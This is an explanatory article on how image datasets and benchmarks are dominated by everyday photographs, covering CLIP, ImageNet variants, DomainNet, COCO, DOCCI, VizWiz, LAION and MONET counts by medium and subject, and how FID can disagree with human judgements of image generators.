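# Image datasets dominated by everyday photographs: missing artwork, drawings and renderings, and the effect on multimodal models

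## What it means for an image dataset to be skewed

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, usually with labels or captions, that researchers use to train or test computer models. Many of the best-known datasets consist mostly of photographs of ordinary things such as dogs, meals, streets and furniture, with few paintings, cartoons or computer renderings. This skew can affect multimodal models, which handle both images and text, for example by describing a picture or generating one from words. A model trained almost entirely on photographs may do worse on a comic strip or a charcoal sketch, and a test made almost entirely of photographs will not reveal the weakness.

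### Training sets and benchmarks

A model learns from a training set by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Researchers then measure its performance on a test set, which contains pictures not used in training. A benchmark is a test set with a fixed scoring rule that many groups share so that they can compare results. The ImageNet challenge, an annual object recognition contest that began in 2010, became the standard large-scale example. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers published training photographs with labels and test photographs without them, and contestants sent their predicted labels to a server for scoring.

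A skewed training set gives a model few examples of the scarce kind of picture to learn from. A skewed test set hides poor performance on those pictures, because a model can fail on nearly every drawing and still score well if drawings make up one image in a hundred.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Much of the evidence on skew concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a caption match. Engineers use it on its own and to process images in larger systems. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls it the backbone of numerous other models, so a gap in what CLIP has learned can affect those models too.

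In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of 400 million pairs of images and text from the public internet. They searched with 500,000 terms, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common terms would not dominate the dataset.

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N genuine image-caption pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every caption, and adjusts both networks so that the N genuine pairs score high and the N² − N mismatches score low. With the batch size of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, each batch contains more than a billion mismatches. If s(i, j) is the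 scaled similarity between image i and caption j, the model's probability that caption j belongs to image i is exp s(i, j) divided by the sum of exp s(i, k) over all captions k in the batch. Training raises this probability for each image's true caption, and likewise raises the probability of the true image for each caption.

CLIP learns from captioned pictures, without a preset list of objects or styles. It can learn "dog" and "watercolour" only from pictures whose captions use those words, so the mix of pictures in the dataset is unusually important.

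Zero-shot classification uses the trained model to sort images into new categories without further training. The user lists the category names, CLIP turns each name into a vector, and the name whose vector is closest to the image's vector is the answer. On ImageNet, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples. This matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier network that was trained on those examples.

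The wording of the names matters. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and captions on the web are rarely a single word, so Radford and colleagues put each name into the sentence "A photo of a …". This raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%, and averaging over 80 different wordings added another 3.5%. It is a sensible default for a set of photographs. It also builds an assumption about how the picture was made into the question, and a tester who moves on to sketches has to remember to change it. (They did change it for satellite images.)

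### Subject and medium

An image dataset can be skewed in subject, meaning what the pictures show, or in medium, meaning how they were made, such as by photography, oil painting, pencil sketching or 3D rendering. A photograph of a mural is still a photograph, though its subject is a work of art. A collection of still lifes in oils could show nothing but fruit and crockery, which are everyday subjects, and contain no photographs. Satellite images would all come from cameras but show hardly anything that people see in daily life.

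*BAM! The Behance Artistic Media Dataset for Recognition Beyond Photography* (Wilber, Fang and colleagues, 2017) labels subject and medium separately. The dataset draws on 65 million images from Behance, a site where professional artists post portfolios. Its labels cover nine subjects, including bicycles, cats, dogs and trees, and seven media, including comics, vector art and watercolour. Crowd workers judged one attribute at a time, so "dog" and "watercolour" are separate labels for the same picture.

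An image's subject and medium are separate properties, but in real collections they are correlated. When Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) looked for artistic versions of ImageNet's categories for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, they found strawberries more easily than radiators. ImageNet's "triceratops" category already had many artistic versions, because nobody can photograph a living triceratops. Adding artwork to a dataset will therefore also change its mix of subjects, unless the makers hold that mix fixed. The two imbalances also need different remedies, since adding ten thousand drawings of dogs would not fix a shortage of images of factory machinery.

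Researchers who study medium at scale often use coarser categories. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, for example, sort images by texture. Natural images are photographs or high-quality renders that keep fine-grained texture. Renditions are sketches, paintings, cartoons or graphics with flat or simplified texture. A third class, "ambiguous", covers collages, images that are mostly text and other mixed cases.

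The texture rule does not sort images exactly by medium. A convincing 3D render counts as natural, although no camera was involved. A stylised figure on a plain wall counts as a rendition, so the photographed mural may count as one too. A tattoo is classed as ambiguous if the hand or back it is on is very visible. These are judgement calls, but they are fairly repeatable. When two more annotators relabelled 3,000 images, the majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time. Because of this rule, a figure for "renditions" is not exactly a figure for "everything except photographs".

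### The standard test sets

ImageNet is the usual photographic baseline. The version used for classification in the ImageNet challenge has 1,000 categories and one correct label per image, with photographs from Flickr (a photo-sharing site) and other search engines. The shortage of art in it was deliberate. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the instruction to the people who checked the images: "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a later test set, ImageNetV2, whose crowd workers also had to avoid drawings and paintings.

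ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet but contains sketches instead of photographs. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced it as a set of 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 per category, from Google searches for "sketch of" followed by the category name. Its makers removed irrelevant results by hand and, where fewer than 50 images remained, added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

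ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 30,000 renditions in 200 of the ImageNet categories. "Rendition" is broad here, because the search terms included not only cartoon, graffiti, embroidery and video game but also toy, sculpture and origami, which yield photographs of solid objects. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports tests on ImageNet-R and points out that the renditions have no matching photographs, so the nearest comparison is with different pictures from the same 200 categories. A gap in scores between the two sets can therefore reflect harder pictures as well as an unfamiliar medium.

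*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, a dataset of about 0.6 million images of 345 kinds of object. The images are divided into six domains, or groups that share a style: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches, "real" images and quickdraw, which contains doodles by players of an online drawing game. Every domain has the same 345 categories, so a researcher can train a model on one domain and test it on another without changing the kinds of object shown. Doing well on a domain that was absent from training is called out-of-domain generalisation, which ImageNet-Sketch was also built to test.

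The labels on these sets are only approximately right. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted 1,000 images from each by hand under their texture rule, with these results:

| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation images) | 934 | 16 | 50 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| DomainNet, real | 836 | 111 | 53 |
| DomainNet, painting | 101 | 795 | 104 |
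| DomainNet, clipart | 48 | 933 | 19 |
| DomainNet, infographics | 134 | 720 | 146 |
| DomainNet, sketch | 24 | 942 | 34 |
| DomainNet, quickdraw | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The rule classified about a tenth of DomainNet's "painting" images as natural and about a tenth of its "real" images as renditions. Some of this may be due to the rule itself, which can count a finely detailed painting as a natural image. Either way, a score on DomainNet's paintings partly measures performance on images that are natural or closely resemble natural ones.

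Unlike the other datasets, COCO (Common Objects in Context) was meant to show "complex everyday scenes containing common objects in their natural context" (Lin, Maire and colleagues, *Microsoft COCO*, 2014). Its 328,000 images cover 91 types of object that a four-year-old would easily recognise. Some of the candidate types came from asking children aged four to eight to name what they saw around them. Crowd workers outlined 2.5 million individual objects, and each image also has five written captions, which made COCO useful for training and testing systems that describe pictures.

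Lin and colleagues wanted COCO's images to vary in how objects were arranged. Earlier collections leaned towards what they call iconic views, with one large object in the centre of a tidy picture, and they wanted clutter and half-hidden objects. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal testing, still describes COCO in those terms. Everyday subjects were the stated goal, so it is unfair to fault COCO for lacking watercolours. The criticism applies more to anyone who treats a COCO score as a measure of understanding pictures in general.

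### Three ways of gathering images

Dataset makers can take the pictures themselves, search a photo-sharing site, or crawl the web.

Taking new photographs for a dataset gives control over camera, lighting and angle, but limits the range of images. An early example is Office, a set of 4,110 images in 31 categories, partly shot in offices with a good camera and a webcam and partly copied from Amazon's product pages. Peng and colleagues describe Office and its successors as small and limited by their particular settings. A dataset photographed this way misses whatever lies outside the places its photographers go. It also misses every medium except photography, unless a poster or a drawing appears in a photograph.

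Searching Flickr reaches many more photographers. Lin and colleagues chose it because amateurs' uploads tend to include fewer iconic views, and they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" because "dog" alone returned large, centred dogs. The results are still limited to what amateurs photograph. In *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research*, Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues (2015) warn of photographer's bias, meaning that photographs within a given field are somewhat predictable. Of the ten image and video datasets they compared, eight contained only real images, one only clipart scenes, and one a mixture.

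Search also depends on the words that uploaders supply. Radford and colleagues found that only 15 million of the 100 million Flickr photos in YFCC100M had a title or description in ordinary English. Flickr does have plenty of art, since Hendrycks and colleagues found most of ImageNet-R there. ImageNet lacks art mainly because its makers asked for photographs and told the people checking the images to reject everything else.

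Crawling collects images from web pages along with the text around them. LAION-400M, the best-studied public example, has 400 million pairs from pages archived between 2014 and 2021. No person checked the images; its makers used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) rebuilt ImageNet from LAION by matching captions alone. The pictures within a category were much more varied than in the original, and models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new version. Their explanation is that people who look at each candidate image tend to keep the stereotypical ones, whereas captions contain too little information for such narrow selection.

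A crawl also has gaps, because it drops pictures without text and depends on captions that leave out most objects. In one densely labelled set of photographs, Ferraro and colleagues found that a caption mentioned on average 2.7 of about 8 main objects. Filtering with CLIP may remove more pictures, because those that CLIP matches poorly to their captions are the most likely to fall below the threshold. Even so, crawled collections contain a far larger share of renditions than ImageNet does.

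### Over-represented compared with what

Photographs are over-represented in a dataset when their share of it exceeds their share of a reference distribution, the mix of images that serves as the standard. The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. In DomainNet, the "real" domain averages about 510 of roughly 1,750 images per category, or 29%. Real images are over-represented by a factor of about 1.7 if the standard is an equal share for each of the six domains (17%), but under-represented if it is an even split between real images and everything else.

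One option is to measure skew against all images online. This suits claims about whether a training set reflects the web, but nobody has a full list of those images, and LAION, the obvious substitute, has already been filtered. The mix of images also varies across the web. Wilber and colleagues roughly estimate that graphic design and advertising make up a third of the content on Behance, and that photography, drawing and illustration together make up another third.

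For a product, the natural standard for judging skew is the images its users submit. An app for identifying garden plants will receive mostly photographs, unlike a tool for illustrators. This standard matters most for judging whether a model serves its users, but it is hard for outsiders to apply because the company holds the records.

Giving each medium an equal share requires no such records. It suits a test meant to expose weaknesses, since strong results on a common medium can't mask weak results on a rare one. But it is hard to decide what counts as one medium. Artists distinguish oil from acrylic, but Wilber and colleagues judged the two too hard for the average crowd worker to tell apart. DomainNet counts sketches and quickdraw doodles as separate domains, and merging them would raise every other domain's equal share from a sixth to a fifth.

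The same problem affects subjects. ImageNet accuracy gives every category equal weight. When Shirali and Hardt weighted the categories in their rebuilt set by how often each occurs in LAION, accuracy fell by a further 5 to 10 percentage points, with the same models and pictures. Radford and colleagues similarly complain that it is unclear what real task CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny images, stands for, even though the source of its images is known. In 2015, Ferraro and colleagues recommended that makers publish each new dataset with measurements against a general "background" collection. For captions, they could use the Brown corpus, a balanced sample of English. For pictures, they used no background collection, and recorded whether the images were abstract or real and whether objects had bounding boxes drawn around them.

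## A documented case: photographs taken by one researcher and his family

Dataset makers can often explain how a skew arose, even if nobody has measured it. *DOCCI* (Onoe, Rane and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually detailed account of a dataset whose makers or contributors took the photographs themselves. The dataset, also called DOCCI (Descriptions of Connected and Contrasting Images), pairs 14,847 photographs with English descriptions averaging 136 words. Researchers can use it to test models that describe or generate images. Jason Baldridge, a co-author and researcher at Google, took the photographs with his family.

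Baldridge describes in an appendix how the collection began. In the summer of 2021 he was exploring the limits of early versions of Parti, an image generator Google was developing. That August, rain delayed one of his son's tennis matches, and he noticed that the wet court had a basketball hoop in a back corner. He thought a library of such scenes would be useful for testing whether a model could reproduce them from a description. He planned to take a couple of hundred pictures. By September 2022 he had about 15,000, partly because the family was making up for travel it had missed during the pandemic.

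### What the photographs show

Most of the photographs were taken with an iPhone in the United States. They span more than fifteen states, especially California, Florida, Nevada, New York, Arkansas and Texas. A few come from other countries, including India, Iceland and Italy. Onoe and colleagues write that the choice of subjects was "driven largely by opportunity". Common objects include domestic and wild animals, plants, artwork, vehicles, toys, rivers, rocks and buildings.

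Many of these subjects reflect one family's life. Tennis appears often because the son played in tournaments, and the family's trips to them also led to photographs of various hotel rooms. Cars are another favourite subject because Baldridge restored old sports cars in high school. He also lists Texan farm animals, graffiti and the view from Google's office tower in Austin. Fifteen things recur in the dataset, including particular cats, dogs and vehicles, and are tagged so that researchers can find every picture of them. On the project page, Onoe and colleagues give the example of Tiger, a grey tabby cat. The family also got a labradoodle and another cat during the project and photographed both at various ages.

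Baldridge staged a fair number of the scenes, often with his children's toys, to test known weaknesses of image generators, such as counting and spatial relations. One picture shows four toy horses in a row on the side of a bathtub, one of them a third the size of the others. Another shows a live cat in front of a television with a cat on the screen. He also looked for the same thing in several forms, so there are real horses, horse statues, carved horses and toy horses.

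He also excluded faces, so people appear mostly as statues, shadows or hands, and he deleted pictures of clouds, caves and fields that were not distinctive enough. The photographs are therefore a selective record even of what one Texan family saw in a year. Onoe and colleagues acknowledge that the images are biased in both content and geography, and they hope that others will donate photographs to widen the range. Because of where the pictures were taken, they preferred annotators based in the United States for the final stage of writing, who were more likely to recognise what the pictures showed.

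### What the documentation can establish

This is good evidence about DOCCI because it comes from the people who chose the pictures and had little to gain by admitting bias. But it does not measure the bias, and the appendices contain no table of images by subject or medium. The closest is a bar chart of the 50 objects that an off-the-shelf detection program found most often, and the accompanying text gives no figures. Label counts would not give shares of images anyway, since one photograph of a car park can contain many cars. Onoe and colleagues have released object labels with the dataset, so another researcher could make a tally, though it would include the program's mistakes.

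DOCCI's makers used a language model to extract how often the descriptions mention certain kinds of difficulty. Spatial relations come up in 99.9% of descriptions, counts in 54.6% and written text in 23.3%. These figures show that DOCCI tests what its makers intended, but they don't measure how many pictures show pets or tennis courts.

Some of this information gets lost when other people describe the dataset. The *Dataset Card for DOCCI*, on the download site Hugging Face, has only the placeholder "More Information Needed" under the heading for biases. A table comparing description datasets in *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) lists the source of DOCCI's images as the web. Baldridge also took a further set of photographs that have no descriptions, and its reported size varies from 8,932 in the paper to about 9,600 on the project page and 9,932 on the dataset card.

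An account of one dataset also cannot show how common its biases are. A different photographer might have spent those weekends taking pictures in museums. DOCCI is far too small to represent the collections of hundreds of millions of images that developers use for training, and the contents of those collections need to be counted separately. Knowing that a test lacks certain kinds of images does not establish that models would fail on them.

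### Artwork as an object in a scene

Artwork is among DOCCI's common objects, but it appears as part of a photographed scene. One test picture shows a mural of a dog and a cat leaning out of the window of a blue car. Its description covers the painted animals as well as the parking spaces in front of the wall, the shadow across those spaces and the real clouds above.

Onoe and colleagues gave this description to three image generators. Google's Imagen produced a photorealistic dog and cat instead of a mural. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 combined a real car in the car park with a drawing of the animals. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open model, produced the wrong number of cats and put a dog in a physically impossible place. So DOCCI does test one skill that involves medium, which is distinguishing painted things from real ones within a scene.

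DOCCI does not test models on pictures that are entirely drawings or paintings. A model describing a page of a comic has no surrounding wall, daylight or parked car to help it, and may have to recognise a hand from three or four lines. A tightly cropped photograph of a mural comes close to this, but Onoe and colleagues do not report how many such photographs DOCCI contains. Every reference picture in DOCCI is a photograph, so the dataset also cannot show how well an image generation model would carry out a request for a watercolour.

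Ananthram and colleagues built DOCENT, a test made up entirely of artwork, with 1,750 works from the US National Gallery of Art. Most are paintings, with some sketches, statues and lithographs. On average, they contain nearly twice as many people as the images in existing tests of detailed description. A dataset like DOCCI, which excludes faces, therefore misses much of what painters have traditionally painted, as well as how they painted it.

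### Three image generators and a distance from photographs

Onoe and colleagues also ran a larger comparison of the same three generators, using 4,966 of the 5,000 test descriptions because DALL-E 3's content filter rejected the other 34. One of their measures of image quality was Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a reference set of real ones.

To calculate FID, a researcher first runs every image through Inception-V3, an image classifier, and keeps the vector of features that it computes. The next step is to find the mean of the vectors in each set and their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If μ_g and Σ_g are the mean and covariance for the generated images, and μ_r and Σ_r are those for the reference images, then

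FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_gΣ_r)^{1/2})

where Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the generated images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the real ones a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The FID is then 4 + 1 = 5. Lower is better, and two sets with identical statistics score zero.

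FID does not measure whether an image matches its prompt, because the formula does not include the prompts. A good score means only that the images as a group resemble the reference set, which here consisted of DOCCI's photographs, most of them phone snapshots.

Annotators ranked the three models' images for 100 descriptions that Baldridge's team had chosen as especially difficult, considering both image quality and fit to the description. In a separate check on 100 samples, annotators answered questions about whether each image contained what its description specified.

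| Images | FID (lower is better) | Mean human rank (1 is best) | Content score from annotators (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 23.69 | 2.38 | 69.8 |
| Imagen | 28.13 | 1.84 | 77.3 |
| DALL-E 3 | 32.37 | 1.42 | 85.6 |
| Random DOCCI photographs | 13.71 | – | – |

Ranking the models by FID exactly reversed the human judges' order. SDXL had the best FID but the worst human rank, while DALL-E 3 had the worst FID but the best human rank. The last row shows that photographs drawn at random from DOCCI's training portion, without regard to the descriptions, had a much better FID than any of the models.

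The style of the reference set may explain the reversal. If DALL-E 3's images looked more polished or more like illustrations than SDXL's, they would be further from phone snapshots, even if people liked them better. Onoe and colleagues did not test this, which they could have done by asking people how photographic each image looked or by recalculating the scores against a reference set of illustrations. They also tried two newer distance measures that use other features, and SDXL came first on both, so the choice of Inception-V3 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, all three measures used the same reference photographs.

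The length of the descriptions, rather than style, could explain the human ranking. SDXL accepts only 77 tokens (words or parts of words) and Imagen 128, while DALL-E 3 accepts 4,000 characters. A typical DOCCI description has 136 words, so SDXL never received a large part of it. People would notice the missing details, but FID would barely change, because a realistic picture of half the scene still resembles a photograph. Onoe and colleagues think DALL-E 3 probably led on content because of its longer input limit. Three models and 100 ranked prompts are too few to separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

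Other studies find that FID can disagree with human preference. *Human Preference Score* (2023) reports no significant difference in FID between images people preferred and images they passed over. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), FID correctly favoured the preferred images when the prompts were COCO's short captions. With longer descriptions of COCO photographs, it favoured the wrong set in two of three comparisons. The reference images were photographs in both cases, which suggests that harder prompts can make FID disagree with people even when the style of the reference images stays the same.

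FID is sensitive to the choice of reference set. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) reports an FID of 13.05 against COCO photographs for images generated from COCO captions, and 64.06 for images generated from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by users of an image generator. The DiffusionDB prompts differ from COCO captions in subject as well as style, so the gap does not isolate the effect of style.

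Researchers still use photographs as the standard. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) reports FID for 10,000 generated images against COCO photographs, and a CLIP score for which every image's text begins "A photo depicts". *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) proposes a version of the Fréchet distance that accounts for the prompt. This should make it harder for unrelated photographs to score well, but the result still depends on which real images the researcher chooses.

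### Photographs taken by people who need help

Baldridge photographed things he came across and found interesting, while the people who took the photographs in VizWiz-Captions wanted to know what was in front of them. In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) collected captions for 39,181 photographs that blind people had sent to remote helpers through a phone app called VizWiz. The senders included a question with 84% of the photographs.

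These photographs also show everyday things, but the mix is very different. Of these images, 63% contain text, according to a majority of the five crowd workers who captioned each one. Typical captions mention a can of ravioli or a box of batteries, where the label holds the information the photographer needs. In DOCCI, 23.3% of descriptions mention text, even though its maker looked for interesting text. The two figures come from different methods, so the comparison is rough. Many of the VizWiz pictures are also hard to make out. For 9% of them, most of the five workers judged the image too poor to describe, and for another 22.6%, one or two workers did.

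Gurari and colleagues compared the 3,000 most common words in their VizWiz captions with the 3,000 most common in COCO's and found an overlap of 54.4%. They also report that their captions cover only 1% of ImageNet's categories, 11% of COCO's and 34% of those in Places205, a dataset of 205 kinds of scene. These percentages are probably too low, so the word overlap is better evidence of a mismatch. Places205 shares 70 categories with another scene dataset, and all 70 appear in the VizWiz captions. Since 70 is 34% of 205, they seem to have counted only the shared categories.

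The mismatch affected how well models performed. Gurari and colleagues tested three captioning systems that other researchers had trained on COCO. On the VizWiz photographs, the systems scored between 19 and 20 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption agrees with human ones. Versions trained on VizWiz images scored between 48 and 61. Some of the improvement may come from learning how VizWiz captions are usually worded, which CIDEr rewards. Even so, a model trained on one set of everyday photographs can do badly on another without any change of medium.

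### Newer hand-taken datasets

*What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) introduced Common-O Bench, a test that gives a model two scenes and asks which objects appear in both. All the images were new when it came out, but only 45% of its roughly 10,500 examples use real photographs. The other 55% use scenes that Ross and colleagues rendered in Unreal Engine, software for making video games.

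Four machine learning researchers with no particular training in photography took the real pictures on their phones. Each chose up to seven objects and a background, such as a blanket or a kitchen counter, and photographed the scene repeatedly while adding one object at a time. They then rearranged the objects on a new background. The objects are mostly small household things such as mugs, pens and headphones. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of objects, backgrounds and locations may reflect the photographers' biases. Their rules excluded people, brands and animals, so the dataset has no live pets, which are very common in DOCCI, a dataset made in much the same way.

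The best models they tested, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, gave completely correct answers to 35% of the questions. Models generally did worse on the renders than on the photographs. This may not be an effect of medium, because the renders also had stranger contents, such as green marble backgrounds and a rubber duck as big as a remote control. Ross and colleagues suggest that these features may differ from what the models saw in training. Realistic renders are also a limited remedy for a shortage of art, because they count as natural images under the texture rule.

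A list of required subjects can reduce the influence of the photographers' habits and broaden the range of subjects, but the images are still all photographs. *Places in the Wild* (2026), a dataset of high-resolution photographs by a research team, covers a long list of scene types, including courthouses, laundromats, hayfields and Japanese gardens.

### The case for hand-taken images

When researchers take their own photographs, the rights are much clearer than for images from the web. A single owner donated DOCCI's photographs under a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to reuse them with credit. The team also checked every image for private information and blurred any faces, phone numbers and web addresses it found. Nobody checked the images in LAION-400M this way. But this care also left DOCCI with hardly any people.

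New photographs also cannot have been in the training data of existing models. This matters because a model can score well on a test made of web images simply by having seen them before. Once the new photographs are released, however, later models can be trained on them. DOCCI has been public since 2024, and Onoe and colleagues set aside 9,647 of its images for training. Ross and colleagues accept that contamination is hard to avoid once a benchmark is online.

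The strongest argument for taking the photographs oneself is that the photographer can create hard cases on purpose. A search of Flickr is unlikely to produce a series of pictures of the same green apples in different numbers and arrangements, but Baldridge could make one in a few minutes. He could also tell the annotators things a picture might not show, such as the make of a car or whether the sun was rising or setting. The descriptions are precise as a result. Given one description and five similar photographs, annotators picked the right photograph 97.1% of the time.

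Drawings could offer all of these advantages too. An illustrator could draw three red cups and a blue one, release the drawing under the same licence, and be sure that no existing model had trained on it. The main obstacle is probably time. Baldridge says that he mostly "just snapped something quickly", and at that speed he could collect thousands of images in a year, which few illustrators could match. Museum collections such as the one behind DOCENT offer many finished works in the public domain, but many of these have been online for years, so models may already have trained on them.

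## Counts of what large datasets contain

Jason Baldridge could explain where DOCCI's pictures came from because he took them, but nobody can do that for a hundred million images from the web. Researchers instead have a program label the images, or a sample of them, and count the labels to estimate the share of each kind. Two programs can produce very different estimates for the same collection.

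### Medium, counted from captions

PixelProse is a set of more than 16 million web images with long captions. Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Prose*, describe how Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision model wrote the captions, following prompts that asked it to include each image's style. They then searched the style part of each caption for keywords and sorted the images accordingly:

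| Category | Share of PixelProse | Sample keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 85.9% | photograph |
| Paintings and drawings | 4.3% | paint, draw, sketch, comic, anime |
| 3D renderings | 3.5% | render, 3D |
| Digital art | 1.0% | digital, CGI, vector |
| Charts and diagrams | 0.5% | chart, plot, table, map |
| Other | 4.8% | – |

Paintings, drawings, renderings and digital art together make up 8.8% of the images, or about 1.4 million. The "Other" category covers screenshots, medical images and captions that fit nowhere else.

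The accuracy of these figures depends on Gemini's choice of words. Two of the five prompts gave "photograph" as an example of a style, which may have encouraged the model to use it. Some keywords are also ambiguous, since a "digital photograph" is not digital art. Singla and colleagues checked by hand how well the captions transcribed text in the images, but report no such check of the style categories.

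Some of the skew in PixelProse comes from its sources. About 9.1 million of its images are from CC12M, a filtered web crawl, and 6.2 million are from CommonPool, a more loosely filtered one. The remaining 1.2 million are from RedCaps, which draws on 350 Reddit forums chosen for general photographs with few people in them.

### A classifier for natural images and renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted images by medium differently, by training classifiers on hand-labelled images. They used about 200 million images from LAION-400M, after near-duplicates had been removed. One annotator labelled 19,000 of them as natural, rendition or ambiguous, following the texture rule, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 images an hour. A rough classifier first suggested a label for each image, and the annotator corrected its mistakes in batches of 25. This saves time, but the suggestions may influence how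 the annotator labels borderline images.

They used 13,000 of the labelled images for training, 3,000 for setting thresholds and 3,000 for testing. After comparing several methods, they kept two classifiers, both built on CLIP. To detect natural images, they trained CLIP's image network further with a new final layer that scores all three classes. To detect renditions, they used a method that estimates how much more likely an image is to come from one group than another. An image counts as ambiguous if the two classifiers disagree.

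Each classifier outputs a score, so the count depends on the threshold an image's score must reach to be flagged. Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class that gets flagged. At the default thresholds, precision is 79% for natural images and 77% for renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also set strict thresholds that raise both precision figures to 98% but greatly reduce recall. The strict rendition classifier flags only 35% of the renditions in the validation set.

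| Dataset and threshold | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training set, default | 89.20% | 9.62% | 1.18% |
| ImageNet training set, strict | 36.00% | 63.60% | 0.40% |
| LAION without duplicates, default | 60.74% | 25.41% | 13.86% |
| LAION without duplicates, strict | 28.40% | 63.70% | 7.90% |

The strict figures are meant as lower bounds and the default ones as balanced estimates. By the default estimate, renditions make up about 12 times as large a share of LAION as of ImageNet. LAION has roughly 28 million of them, and ImageNet has roughly 15,000.

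The default estimate for LAION is probably too low. On test sets that people also labelled by hand, the classifiers find fewer renditions than the annotator did:

| Test set | Renditions by hand | Renditions by classifier (default) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation images) | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 93.7% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 85.9% | 64.4% |
| DomainNet, painting | 79.5% | 56.3% |

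Paintings show the largest shortfall, perhaps because many have fine texture.

Of the 19,000 hand-labelled LAION images, 4,978 (26%) are renditions. The annotator may have added renditions to the validation and test portions, which have exactly 1,000 images of each class, but renditions still make up 23% of the 13,000 training images. The strict count flags 7.9% of images. Multiplying that by its precision (98%) and dividing by its recall (35% on the validation images, 41% on the test images) gives a true share of roughly 19% to 22%. About a fifth to a quarter of LAION is therefore a better estimate than a seventh.

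The labelling rules also class stylised book covers and infographics with simplified drawings as renditions, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of LAION is art. A photorealistic 3D image counts as natural under these rules but as a rendering in PixelProse, so the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing.

### Subject, counted two ways in MONET

MONET is an open dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs for training image generators, released in May 2026. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built it by filtering 2.9 billion pairs from nine sources. About 62% of the final images come from two web crawls, LAION and COYO, and 18% from two Flickr collections. Another 13% were made by image generators. The team removed small images, near-duplicates, watermarked pictures and pictures from stock-photo sites. They kept images from the two crawls only if an aesthetic predictor,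 a model that scores visual appeal, gave them at least 5.

They used two programs to identify what each image shows. YOLO is an object detector limited to 80 of COCO's categories, while CLIP compared each image with about 2,700 class names. They kept up to five labels per image from each program and grouped the labels into broad subjects, so the results are best read as shares of labels, not of images. They also quote the shares that the developers of Qwen-Image, Alibaba's image generator, reported for the model's training data.

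| Subject | MONET, detector | MONET, CLIP | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 41.3% | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| People | 35.3% | 22.5% | 12.9% |
| Nature | – | 16.5% | 12.5% |
| Urban scenes | – | 15.8% | 13.6% |
| Food and drink | 4.5% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Design, art and graphics | 2.1% | 9.3% | 27.4% |

The first two columns describe the same images, but the share for design, art and graphics is more than four times as high in the second. The detector detects only the categories on its list, and "book" was the only COCO category that Aubin and colleagues could assign to design, so its 2.1% is in effect a count of books. A poster that shows no book, person or household object adds nothing to the detector's total.

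CLIP's longer list of classes makes its figures more believable, and Aubin and colleagues prefer them. But they put every class name into the sentence "a photo of a …", even for things that are not photographs. The wording suits a photo of a plate of pasta, but a logo file may match "a photo of a logo" less well than "a logo". This could lower the measured design share by an unknown amount, since they do not report results with other wordings.

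Grouping the labels can also place design images under other subjects. In one of Aubin and colleagues' examples, CLIP correctly linked an infographic to whiskey, but the image was then grouped under food and drink. In other examples, CLIP's labels included "machinist" for a picture with no people and "arctic animals" for one with no visible animals. Aubin and colleagues kept five labels because, when CLIP makes mistakes, the top label is often one of them.

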